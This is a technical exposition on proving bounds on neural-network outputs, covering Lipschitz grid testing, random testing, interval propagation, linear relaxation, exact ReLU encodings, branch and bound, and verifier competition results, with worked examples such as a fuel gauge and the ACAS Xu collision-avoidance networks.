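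For the fuel gauge, a grid with 100 steps in each of the five variables that describe the tank has about 10¹⁰ corners. At the speed Jia and Rinard measured, one processor core would take about 80 minutes to test them all. A correct gauge shows 5,000 kg, the upper limit, for a full tank, so adding any margin to the tested outputs puts the proven bound above the limit. If each variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and K is 10,000 kg, the margin is about 150 kg. The procedure could then prove that the gauge never shows much more than 5,150 kg, but not that it never shows more than 5,000 kg. Clipping the output guarantees the 5,000 kg limit with almost no computation.

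The second part of the procedure is more valuable, because it bounds the difference between the network and the table, which a clip can't do. The simplest way would be to treat the difference as one function and add the two Lipschitz constants. That ignores the fact that a well-trained network rises and falls along with the table. Zakrzewski therefore compares their slopes at the corners as well as their values. He then needs a second constant, K′, which limits how fast the slopes can change. Inside a cell, the difference is at most

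ē + G·D + ½(K′ of the network + K′ of the table)·D₂.

Here ē is the mean difference at the corners, G is the steepest rise of the difference from any corner into the cell, and D₂ is the largest mean squared distance from a point to the corners.

Suppose the only input is depth and the corners are 0.1 metres apart. The network is 4 kg too high at one corner and 6 kg too high at the other, and the difference changes by at most 20 kg per metre at those corners. K′ is 400 for the network and zero for the table, where interpolation between two entries gives a straight line. D is 0.05 and D₂ is 0.005, so the bound is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 kg. If the network and the table can each rise by 2,500 kg per metre, the simple method gives 5 + 5,000 × 0.05 = 255 kg, which is too loose to prove a tolerance of 50 kg.

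Sensor noise adds another term, because noise that moves the readings by at most a distance r can change the output by at most K·r. Zakrzewski suggests making the noise limits wider than the sensors require if the engineer suspects that the computer model of the tank is inaccurate. This works as long as the wider limits cover the model's errors, which someone has to establish by measurement.

### How large the constants are

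Zakrzewski's calculation uses the absolute values of the weights and a pessimistic estimate of each sigmoid's slope, which is almost exactly the method Armstrong predicted would give a uselessly large bound. On Armstrong's own network, however, the result is only twice the true steepest slope, about 400. The result is too high because the formula allows both hidden units to be steepest at the same input, whereas one is steep near 1/4 and the other near 3/4.

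His prediction is much more accurate for networks with many layers. The easiest way to get K is to multiply the layers' constants, but the errors multiply too. Suppose one layer stretches distances tenfold in one direction and leaves the other direction alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they stretch every distance exactly tenfold, but the product of their constants is 100. For fifteen such pairs, the product is 10³⁰ and the true value is 10¹⁵. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this product the "trivial bound" and describes it as loose when nothing constrains the weights.

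Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers look for better upper bounds. The most accurate methods consider all layers together and search for the smallest bound K that satisfies a matrix inequality built from the weights and the possible slopes of the activation functions. This problem is a semidefinite program, which software can solve reliably, but the time required rises steeply with depth. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out that the result is still only an upper bound, even with a single hidden layer.

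Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split the large problem into a series of small ones, so the time grows only in proportion to the number of layers. They also calculate K for a limited region of inputs by working out which values can reach each hidden unit from that region, and therefore how steep its activation function can be there, much as Zakrzewski suggested for his cells.

They tried it on a network with five inputs and 30 layers of 128 units. Multiplying the layers' constants gave a bound of 3.07 × 10¹⁰ on the slope, while the slope at the centre of the region they studied was 0.0015. As they shrank the region from a radius of 5 to 1/3,125, their own bounds fell by many orders of magnitude and came close to the slope at the centre, leaving almost no room for improvement in the smallest regions. The slope at the centre can't show how loose the product was for the larger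 regions, where the network may be much steeper.

The improvement was smaller on a network with three hidden layers, trained to read handwritten digits with a penalty on steep slopes. The product of the constants was 236. Using local bounds instead of this product, they could prove a digit's label safe against changes about six times as large, on average.

Using these local bounds in grid testing takes a lot of computation. One of Xu and Sivaranjani's two more accurate variants became tight at a radius of about 1/125. Covering a five-dimensional box with sides of length 1 takes about 50 billion regions of that size, and each region needs its own bound calculation, which is slower than a single test. An analyst would do better to start with large regions and divide only those where the bound is still too wide.

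*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports on very large transformer language models trained with a limit on K. A model with 145 million weights and a K below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. To match the 39.4% of a standard model, the upper bound on K had to rise to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, but no grid of tests could use a bound that large.

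### What random tests can show

When neither a complete test nor a grid is practical, the tester can still draw inputs at random. Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs, weighted by how often the tester draws them. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If n tests all pass, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, that is one in a thousand. The confidence refers to the method: if the rate were really one in a thousand or higher, at most about 5% of such test runs would end without a failure.

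Random testing is the only method here that needs no more tests for five thousand inputs than for five, because the number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula. It can also find faults that lie between evenly spaced test points. If x can lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000, Armstrong's network passes all 1,001 tests at whole numbers, but its output breaks the limit on about a thousandth of the range. About 3,000 random tests would find the fault with 95% probability.

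Random testing can easily miss a smaller fault. Suppose a network with ten inputs has a pit that covers a tenth of the range of each. The pit takes up 10⁻¹⁰ of the domain, and a billion random tests miss it nine times out of ten. If they all pass, the tester can correctly claim a failure rate below three in a billion, but the tank may still reach a state inside the pit, where the fuel gauge's output is out of range.

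To compare a failure rate per test with an aviation standard, the tester also has to convert it to a rate per hour. If the gauge takes a reading every second, it takes 3,600 an hour. Showing less than one failure per billion hours then requires a rate below 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per reading, and so about 10¹³ tests without a failure, which would take three hours at a billion tests a second. The tests also need realistic inputs and a random-number generator that doesn't repeat itself over that many draws.

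The tests must also be independent of the network. If a test fails and the engineers retrain the network until it passes, the new weights depend on the old tests. Those tests no longer count towards n, and the tester has to draw a fresh set.

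## How do the trained weights yield a bound on the output?

An analyst who has the weights can bound the output for a whole box of inputs in a single calculation, whereas testing runs the network on one input at a time. The simplest method, interval propagation, starts with the lower and upper limits of each input and calculates limits for every hidden unit, layer by layer, and finally for the output.

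### Interval propagation

Take a unit that computes the sum s = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, where each input xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. It is highest in the opposite case, so

b + Σⱼ min(wⱼlⱼ, wⱼuⱼ) ≤ s ≤ b + Σⱼ max(wⱼlⱼ, wⱼuⱼ).

In an example from Albarghouthi, a unit computes 3x + 2y with x between 5 and 10 and y between 20 and 30, so the sum lies between 55 and 90. The unit then applies an activation function, such as the sigmoid or the ReLU. Neither function ever decreases, so if the sum lies between p and q, the unit's output lies between the function's values at p and q. These bounds become the input limits for the next layer.

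For Armstrong's network, with x between 0 and 1, the whole calculation fits in a small table.

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | 0 | 1 |
| First unit's sum, 10 − 40x | −30 | 10 |
| First unit's output | 0.00000 | 0.99995 |
| Second unit's sum, 40x − 30 | −30 | 10 |
| Second unit's output | 0.00000 | 0.99995 |
| Network's output | −40.000 | 39.996 |

The true range is −39.996 to −0.0018, so the upper bound is too high by about 40. The limits for each hidden unit are exact, but the last row adds the first unit's value at x = 0 to the second unit's value at x = 1. The same thing happened earlier, when two separate inputs replaced the network's single one.

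Interval propagation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit, so it does not record that different units may depend on the same input. Albarghouthi shows this with a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the method gives a range of −1 to 1. *SIRA* (2025), which uses interval arithmetic to optimise hardware for neural networks, calls this the dependency problem. The problem usually gets worse with more layers, because each layer starts from limits that may already be too wide.

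The bound is still safe, since the real outputs always lie inside it. A method with this property is sound, meaning it never approves a network that breaks its limits. But if the output of Armstrong's network must stay below 1, an upper bound of 39.996 doesn't show whether it does.

Cutting the domain in two helps a great deal. For x between 0 and 1/2, the second unit's sum is at most −10, so the upper bound becomes

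40 · σ(10) + 40 · σ(−10) − 40 = 0,

because σ(10) and σ(−10) add up to exactly 1. The lower bound is −39.998. The right half is a mirror image of the left, so the output lies between −39.998 and 0 on the whole domain. If the analyst cuts each half again, the upper bound falls to −0.0018. Four passes have then brought both bounds to within 0.002 of the true values, whereas the Lipschitz method needed 401 tests for a margin of 1.

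### Working backwards from a forbidden output

According to Albarghouthi, interval arithmetic first appeared in papers on neural-network verification in 2018. In 1994, two years after the Usenet debate, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* described a closely related method called validity interval analysis. This method gives every unit an interval, including the output, and passes limits both forwards and backwards through the network.

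An analyst can prove that an output can't occur by assuming that it does and finding a contradiction. Take the claim that Armstrong's network never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1. If it did, the outputs of the two hidden units would have to add up to more than 1.025. Neither can be above 0.99995, so each would have to be above 0.025. A sigmoid's output is above 0.025 only if its sum is above −3.67, which requires x to be below 0.35 for the first unit and above 0.65 for the second. No x satisfies both conditions, so the claim is true, and the proof didn't require cutting the domain.

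With more inputs, the contradiction is harder to spot by hand. Thrun used linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The analysis uses it to tighten the intervals one at a time, working forwards and backwards through the network repeatedly. If no set of values can satisfy all the constraints, no input in the box can produce the forbidden output.

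He tried it on a network that calculated the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. Some joint positions would have driven the arm into the table it stood on. One proof showed that the network classified the position as safe whenever the second joint was at no more than 90.5° and the third at no more than 27.3°, whatever the angles of the other joints. This rule covered 17.1% of all joint positions. On average, 11 such rules covered more than half of them, but even 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because the regions that the rules covered became very small near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions.

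Thrun pointed out that linear programming treats each layer of weights separately and so leaves the intervals wider than necessary. The method can therefore fail to prove a rule that is true.

### Straight lines instead of fixed limits

A tighter bound has to account for how each unit's value depends on the input x. Linear relaxation does this by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines, so each unit's limits are formulas in x instead of fixed numbers.

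A network with two ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, x − 2), for x between 0 and 3.

The output is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2 and returns to 0 at x = 3. Interval propagation bounds the first unit between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. It therefore bounds the output between −2 and 2, but the true range is 0 to 1.

Let z be the sum that enters a ReLU, with limits l and u. If both limits are on the same side of zero, the ReLU is itself a straight line over that range, and no approximation is needed. Researchers call such a unit stable. Otherwise l < 0 < u, and

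αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two limits. The lower line passes through the origin.

For the first unit, z = x − 1 runs from −1 to 2, so its output is at most 2x/3. The second unit has a negative weight in the output, so an upper bound on f requires a lower bound on that unit, which is α(x − 2). Together they give

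f(x) ≤ 2x/3 − 2α(x − 2).

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 2 at x = 3, which is no better than interval propagation. With α = 1 it reaches 4 at x = 0. With α = 1/3 the terms in x cancel, and the bound is 4/3 for every x. The same reasoning with upper and lower lines exchanged gives a lower bound of −2/3.

Several verification programs in the CROWN family work this way. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the steps for a network with many layers:

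1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each of these outputs with one of its two lines. For a lower bound, use the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. Replace each z with its own weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a single linear formula in the inputs. Its lowest value over the box is at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients immediately show which one. Li and colleagues compare the computation needed to that of one backward pass of gradient calculation in training.

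The lines depend on l and u, so the program first needs limits for every hidden unit. It can calculate them by the same procedure, treating each hidden unit as the output. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a program that saves time by skipping this calculation where interval propagation is already exact, as it is for sums in the first hidden layer.

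Sigmoids need different lines, usually tangents to the curve or chords across it. In Armstrong's network, each sigmoid's sum runs from −30 to 10. The best upper line starts at the curve's left end and touches the curve near 3.5. In terms of x, this line is 1.159(1 − x) for the first unit and 1.159x for the second. The terms in x cancel again, so the output is at most 40 × 1.159 − 40, or about 6.4, a much tighter bound than 39.996. The lower bound, −39.996, is exact to the digits shown.

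Linear expressions can also be passed forwards through the network. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, write the output of an unstable ReLU as λz + e, where λ = u/(u − l) and e is a new variable between 0 and λ|l|. In the two-unit example, the output becomes 2/3 + e₁ − 2e₂, with e₁ and e₂ both between 0 and 2/3, so the bounds are again −2/3 and 4/3. On six networks with three to six layers, this method reduced the average width of the output bounds from 210 to 0.41. Most of the 210 came from one very wide network, but the bounds became much narrower on all six.

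The relaxation still treats each ReLU's error as independent of the others. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) adds constraints that link several units and solves the resulting problem by semidefinite programming. This takes a lot of computation, so the method uses the linked constraints only for the final output bounds.

### Encoding a ReLU network exactly

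A ReLU has only two modes, off and on, and within each mode it is linear. An analyst can describe this exactly with a variable t that must be either 0 or 1. In the version used by Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, the unit's output h satisfies

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z + Mt, h ≤ M(1 − t),

where M is a number at least as large as z can be in either direction. If t = 0, the first and third constraints force h = z. If t = 1, the second and fourth force h = 0. Interval propagation can supply M. A value that is too small would exclude inputs that can really occur, and the result would no longer be sound.

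The constraints for all the units, together with the limits on the inputs, form a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial software can search this program for the network's highest possible output. The two-unit example has four combinations of modes to consider.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 1 | 0 |
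| on | off | 1 to 2 | x − 1, from 0 to 1 |
| on | on | 2 to 3 | 3 − x, from 1 down to 0 |
| off | on | none | – |

The last combination is impossible because it would require x to be both below 1 and above 2. The highest output in the other rows is 1, which is the exact maximum.

With 30 units there are over a billion combinations, so a solver tries to avoid checking them all. It first lets every t be a fraction, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If the analyst has replaced M with the unit's own limits, so that h ≤ z − lt and h ≤ u(1 − t), the largest h this allows is exactly the upper line used in linear relaxation. The solver then fixes the t variables at 0 or 1 one at a time, and abandons any combination that can't beat the best output found so far.

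Another exact method encodes the network as a logical formula. Albarghouthi writes each ReLU as a pair of conditions: if z > 0 then h = z, and if z ≤ 0 then h = 0. The analyst adds the input limits and the negation of the claim, such as f(x) > 1.2, and gives the formula to a satisfiability solver. If no values satisfy it, the output never exceeds 1.2. If some do, they include an input that breaks the limit. The formula's length grows only in proportion to the network's size, but solving it is hard because each ReLU can be off or on. If those states were fixed, the problem would be easy.

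Both encodings are complete as well as sound for ReLU networks. A complete method always reaches a verdict given enough time. Linear formulas can't describe a sigmoid exactly, so an encoding of Armstrong's network would have to enclose the curve in a staircase of boxes. For a sum between 0 and 1, one box allows any output from 0.5 to about 0.73.

This encoding is sound but not complete. The solver may combine a sum of 0.1 with an output of 0.7, although σ(0.1) is only 0.525, and report a violation that the network never produces. The analyst can check a reported violation by running the network on that input. If the violation is false, the boxes need to be smaller. Albarghouthi believes that Pulina and Tacchella published the first constraint encoding of a neural network for verification in 2010. Their method also refined its approximation after false counterexamples.

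### Branch and bound

A loose bound that is quick to compute can also lead to an exact answer if the analyst applies it to smaller and smaller pieces of the input domain. Branch and bound calculates a bound for the whole domain and, if that bound doesn't satisfy the limit, splits the domain and calculates a bound for each part. It discards every part whose bound satisfies the limit and keeps splitting the rest until nothing remains or it finds a violation.

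A single cut at the midpoint is enough to make linear relaxation exact in both worked examples.

| Method | Armstrong's network, x from 0 to 1 | Two-unit ReLU network, x from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, one pass | −40 to 39.996 | −2 to 2 |
| Intervals, domain cut in half | −39.998 to 0 | −1.5 to 2 |
| Linear relaxation, one pass | −39.996 to 6.4 | −2/3 to 4/3 |
| Linear relaxation, domain cut in half | −39.996 to −0.0018 | 0 to 1 |
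| True range | −39.996 to −0.0018 | 0 to 1 |

For the ReLU network, the cut is at x = 1.5. The second unit is always off to the left of the cut, and the first unit is always on to the right of it. That leaves only one unstable unit in each half, and the lines that bound that unit happen to be tight enough.

*Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, 2009) uses interval propagation with branch and bound to find the highest output of a trained network. The application is reinforcement learning, where a network estimates how good each possible action is and the program must choose the best one. The method runs the network at the midpoint of each box of inputs and records the highest output so far. Any box whose upper bound is below that output can't contain the maximum.

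They also calculate intervals for the network's slopes. If the slope with respect to some input can't be zero anywhere in a box, the maximum can't lie inside the box, though it could still lie on an edge that is part of the domain's border. In Armstrong's network, for example, the slope is negative everywhere between 0 and 1/4, so the highest output on that stretch must be at x = 0. Running the network once at that point gives the exact value, −0.0018.

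De Weerdt and colleagues replaced plain intervals with polynomials plus an error term. One version, based on Taylor expansions, gave excellent bounds on small boxes but could be worse than plain intervals on large ones. They designed another whose bounds are never wider than those of plain intervals.

When a network has several inputs, the program must choose which one to split. The obvious choice is the one with the longest side of the box. A second rule, described by Li and colleagues, multiplies the length of each side by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and splits the input with the largest product. Suppose a fuel gauge's linear bound changes by 10 kg per degree of tilt, over a range of 10 degrees, and by 2,500 kg per metre of depth, over a range of 2 metres. The products are 100 and 5,000, so the program splits the depth, although its range is the smaller number.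 Li and colleagues usually prefer this rule, but it doesn't always give a better result.

The program first looks for a violation by following the gradient from many starting points. If it finds none, it calculates the linear bounds once for the whole domain, and splits the domain into boxes only if these bounds are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program reports "verified" or "falsified", or "unknown" if it reaches its time limit.

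A program can split on a unit's mode instead of cutting the domain. In the two-unit example, it could consider separately the cases where the second unit is off (x at most 2) and on (x at least 2). Linear relaxation then gives exactly 0 to 1. This splitting always ends for a ReLU network, because the network has finitely many units and is linear once all their modes are fixed.

The program may keep cutting the domain forever if the highest output exactly equals the limit. Suppose the two-unit network must not exceed 1, and the analyst uses plain intervals. A piece that runs from x = 2 to x = 2 + d has an upper bound of 1 + d, however small d is, so the program never completes the proof even though no violation exists. The fuel gauge may cause the same trouble, since a full tank puts it exactly at its limit. Setting the limit at 5,001 kg avoids this, at least in exact arithmetic.

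### Finding the range itself

Output range analysis determines how low and how high the output can go, which is useful before anyone has chosen a limit. Most verifiers check a preset limit. Dutta and colleagues note that an excessive output could lock a robot's arm or command a car's throttle beyond its rated limit. They define the task as finding an interval that contains every output, with ends within a tolerance δ of the true minimum and maximum.

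A verifier that answers only yes or no can do this by bisection. To locate a gauge's highest reading between 4,000 and 6,000 kg to within 1 kg, an analyst would need 11 such answers, each halving the remaining interval. Another possibility is to give the exact encoding to a solver and have it maximise the output directly. Dutta and colleagues considered that expensive, so their program Sherlock alternates between a fast local search and a slower global one:

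1. Choose any input in the domain.
2. Climb from there to higher outputs. Near any input, the same ReLUs stay on and the network is linear, so a linear program finds the best point in that region. Repeat from the new point until the output stops rising. Call the result v.
3. Use the mixed-integer encoding to check whether any input in the whole domain gives an output of at least v + δ.
4. If there is one, go back to step 2 and climb from that input. If not, v + δ is a proven upper bound.

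Suppose the search on the two-unit network starts at x = 0.5, with δ = 0.001. Both units are off, so the output is 0 and the local search has no slope to follow. The global check looks for an output of at least 0.001 and might return x = 1.2, where the output is 0.2. The local search then climbs to the peak at x = 2, where the output is 1. The next global check looks for an output of at least 1.001 and finds none, so Sherlock returns 1.001.

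Every successful check raises v by at least δ, and a network's output on a bounded domain has a maximum, so the procedure must end. It also finds an input where the output is within δ of the proven bound. The same procedure with the directions reversed gives the lower bound. Dutta and colleagues tried Sherlock on a controller with three inputs and two hidden layers of 300 and 200 units, and found that the controller's commands always lie between −2.68772 and 3.00263.

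Researchers have also extended range analysis to networks that learn their activation functions along with their weights. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) approximates each learned function with straight pieces.

### Merging units to shrink the network

The mixed-integer search becomes harder as the number of units grows, so it may help to analyse a smaller network whose output range is certain to contain the original's. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, build such a network by merging units in the same layer. Each connection of a merged unit has an interval as its weight, and the analysis allows any value in that interval.

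Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal multiply a merged unit's outgoing weights by the number of units merged, because otherwise the bound could miss the correct output. Suppose an input of 1 goes to two units, each with a weight of 1, and the output adds their results to give 2. If the merged unit kept incoming and outgoing weights of 1, the output would be 1. If two merged units have connections with weights 7, 10, 8 and 11 to the next merged unit, the new interval is 2 × 7 to 2 × 11, or 14 to 22, rather than 7 to 11.

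The proof treats the merged unit's output as the average of the original units' outputs. If n units have nonnegative outputs vᵢ and weights wᵢ between w_min and w_max, then the sum Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ equals the average output times some number between n·w_min and n·w_max. The merged network's possible outputs therefore always include the original network's output.

Merging identical units doesn't loosen the bound, but merging different ones can make it very loose. In the two-unit ReLU network, the output weights are 1 and −2, so the merged weight ranges from −4 to 2. The merged unit's output lies between 0 and 2, which gives output bounds of −8 and 4. Plain interval propagation gave tighter bounds of −2 and 2.

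Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 units. Their solver did not finish on the original network, but it did on the smaller networks made by merging units. The fewer units they kept, the looser the upper bound became. They chose which units to merge at random, and the bound could vary by a factor of two between choices that kept the same number of units.

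### Which answers are conclusive

The methods differ in what an engineer can conclude when they succeed and when they fail.

| Method | What it returns | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | a safe bound, often very loose | yes | no |
| Validity interval analysis | a proof, or no answer | yes | no |
| Linear relaxation | a safe bound, usually tighter | yes | no |
| Merged units | a safe bound, sometimes very loose | yes | no |
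| Exact encoding of a ReLU network | the exact range, or a proof or counterexample for a given limit | yes | yes |
| Sherlock (ReLU networks) | the range to within δ, with inputs that nearly reach its ends | yes | to within δ |
| Branch and bound on ReLU modes | a proof or a counterexample | yes | yes |
| Branch and bound on the domain | a proof or a counterexample | yes | except when the output can just reach the limit |

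"Complete" here assumes unlimited time, so a program that stops after an hour can return "unknown" whatever its method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition that therefore compares verifiers on speed as well as on the size of network they can handle. The organisers run all the programs themselves on standard hardware.

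If an incomplete method fails to prove a bound, the network may still satisfy it. For example, interval propagation may give a fuel gauge an upper bound of 7,000 kg even though the gauge never shows more than 5,000. But a counterexample is easy to confirm, because the engineer can run the network on that input and check the output.

Bounds estimated from samples are not sound, even when they are very accurate. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example in which the exact method found a maximum output of 18.9 and an estimate from samples gave 18.83. An engineer who relied on the estimate would have approved the network for a limit of 18.85, even though its output can reach 18.9.

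## How large a network and input domain can weight analysis handle?

Given enough time, an exact method can always determine whether a claim about a ReLU network is true. In practice, this can take anywhere from seconds to longer than anyone can wait, depending on the network's size, its number of inputs, how engineers trained it and how much of the input domain the claim covers.

### Why the worst case is hard

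Armstrong's argument about wild values uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true/false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b" and "not a or not b", and the choice must satisfy all of them. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

An analyst can turn any such formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means yes. Each clause becomes a hidden unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The unit for "a or b" is max(0, 1 − a − b), and the unit for "not a or not b" is max(0, a + b − 1).

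Inputs between 0 and 1 cause a problem. At a = b = 1/2 both units give 0, and so do the units for "a or not b" and "not a or b", although no yes/no choice satisfies all four clauses. The network therefore also has to measure the distance dᵢ from each input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Two ReLUs can do this, because dᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1). The output is

f(x) = 1 − (sum of the clause units) − Σᵢ dᵢ.

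The output is exactly 1 at any choice that satisfies every clause, and is never above 0 if no such choice exists. In the second case, rounding each xᵢ of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a point where some clause is false. Each original xᵢ differs from its rounded value by only dᵢ, so that clause's unit still gives at least 1 − Σdᵢ at the original input, and the formula then gives f(x) ≤ 0.

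The highest output is therefore either 1 or at most 0. A fast method for finding it, even to within 0.4, would also solve satisfiability quickly, so allowing a tolerance, as Sherlock does, doesn't avoid the difficulty.

Dutta and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with showing in 2017 that proving even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Armstrong had sketched much the same argument 25 years earlier, but for networks of logic gates, whose inputs are always 0 or 1. He admitted that his example, a network meant to output a constant 0, wasn't a great one, and hoped somebody would build on it.

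The NP-complete question is whether a violation exists. Running the network once on the violating input confirms a violation, but a proof that there is none may be extremely long.

This hardness result concerns the worst case, and its construction needs one input for every variable, so the networks it shows to be hard have many inputs. Having few inputs limits how many combinations of modes the hidden units can have. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line, and p lines cut a plane into at most 1 + p + p(p − 1)/2 pieces. Twenty units therefore have at most 211 combinations, far fewer than the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible if every unit could switch independently. With five inputs, the number is at most 21,700. If the fuel gauge used ReLUs, an analyst could quickly find its exact range by solving a small linear program for each combination.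 More layers allow more combinations, so this count doesn't apply to deep networks.

### The aircraft-collision networks

ACAS Xu has been the standard test case for years. Its 45 small networks replaced a two-gigabyte table of collision-avoidance advice. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLUs, about 13,000 adjustable numbers and five outputs, which are the scores for the possible manoeuvres. In theory, the 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of modes.

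Researchers test these networks against ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. One property, Albarghouthi's example, limits the score for doing nothing to 1,500 when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It puts no condition on the two angles, so it covers a large part of the input domain.

Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex, a solver for such questions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per question so that all 186 would fit into six hours.

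Dutta and colleagues reported that Sherlock was much more efficient than Reluplex. But they compared the two programs on other networks, because the cases that Katz and colleagues had used were not publicly available, so their result does not show how long Sherlock would take on ACAS Xu. In their experiments, Sherlock consistently handled random networks of up to 250 units if most connections were missing, and up to 100 units if none were. It also worked on some trained networks with up to 1,500 units, so the number of units is only a rough guide to difficulty.

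### What current programs can do

The yearly competition VNN-COMP is the best source on what current programs can do. In 2026, its main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Each question consisted of a network, a set of inputs, a claim about the outputs and a time limit, which averaged 141 seconds. Most teams ran their programs on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150, which discouraged guessing.

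Alpha-beta-CROWN, the program described by Li and colleagues, came first in both 2025 and 2026. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in 2026.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed counts for the earlier year. In the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 2,575 questions, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. NeuralSAT came next with 2,437. When the organisers allowed for small rounding differences, alpha-beta-CROWN scored 1,600 points, the highest possible. The best program in each of the 16 groups of questions gets 100 points however many questions it leaves open, so the top score doesn't mean that alpha-beta-CROWN answered everything.

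SobolBox, which relies on sampling, was the least reliable entrant. When the organisers accepted only counterexamples that broke a limit exactly, 55 of its results were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with seven for all the other programs together. When they allowed for small rounding differences, the figures rose to 437 and 58, because the extra counterexamples contradicted more claims that no violation existed.

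The share of questions solved would be hard to interpret anyway, because the people who propose them often leave out the easy ones. For one set of image classifiers, they removed every image for which a basic linear relaxation gave a proof. Another set, ReluSplitter, contains existing networks rewritten to compute the same function with fewer stable units, which makes them harder to verify.

A test with no such selection gives a more useful figure. Alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, or 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. Those runs alone took about 35 days of computing. The classifiers had been through certified training, so the tool would probably do worse on an ordinary network of the same size.

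Recent improvements to the solvers mostly reduce the number of pieces that branch and bound has to examine. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) removes the part of a box that a linear bound has already verified. This can help with the earlier two-unit network, for example. Suppose its output must not exceed 1.2 for x between 0 and 3. The best single-pass bound was 4/3, which is too high, but another valid bound, f(x) ≤ 2x/3, proves the claim for every x up to 1.8. From 1.8 to 3, the first unit is always on, and a new linear bound gives f(x) ≤ 1. This completes the proof with one further bound, whereas cutting the domain in half would require two.

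The alpha-beta-CROWN team says that clipping can cut running time by more than half on some control problems, though the gain surely varies by problem.

Davis (2026) studies how to choose the next split. A program with lookahead tries several candidate splits and compares the results before choosing one. This takes extra work at each step, but it consistently sped up both alpha-beta-CROWN and another verifier, Marabou. Neither improvement changes the worst case.

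### Small regions and whole domains

The largest networks in the competition have over a hundred million weights, but most questions about large networks concern only tiny regions of inputs. The table shows some of the questions set in 2026. The programs may not have been able to answer all of them.

| Task of the network | Inputs | Adjustable numbers | Region in one question | Average time limit |
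|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | changes to one or more pixels of one picture | 20 minutes |
| Label small pictures in 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | small changes to one picture | 100 seconds |
| Predict settings for a power grid | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | demand close to one known case | 10 minutes |
| Steer a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 203,000 | one piece of the domain | 15 minutes |
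| Avoid aircraft collisions | 5 | 13,000 | up to a large part of the domain | 116 seconds |
| Certify that a controller is safe | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | the whole domain | about 90 seconds |
| Compute a two-level lattice function | 2 | 17,000–67 million | the whole domain | 10 minutes |

A small input region is easier to analyze because most ReLUs are stable there. For x between 1.4 and 1.6, one unit in the two-unit network is always on and the other is always off. The output is then linear in x, so a single pass gives its exact range, 0.4 to 0.6.

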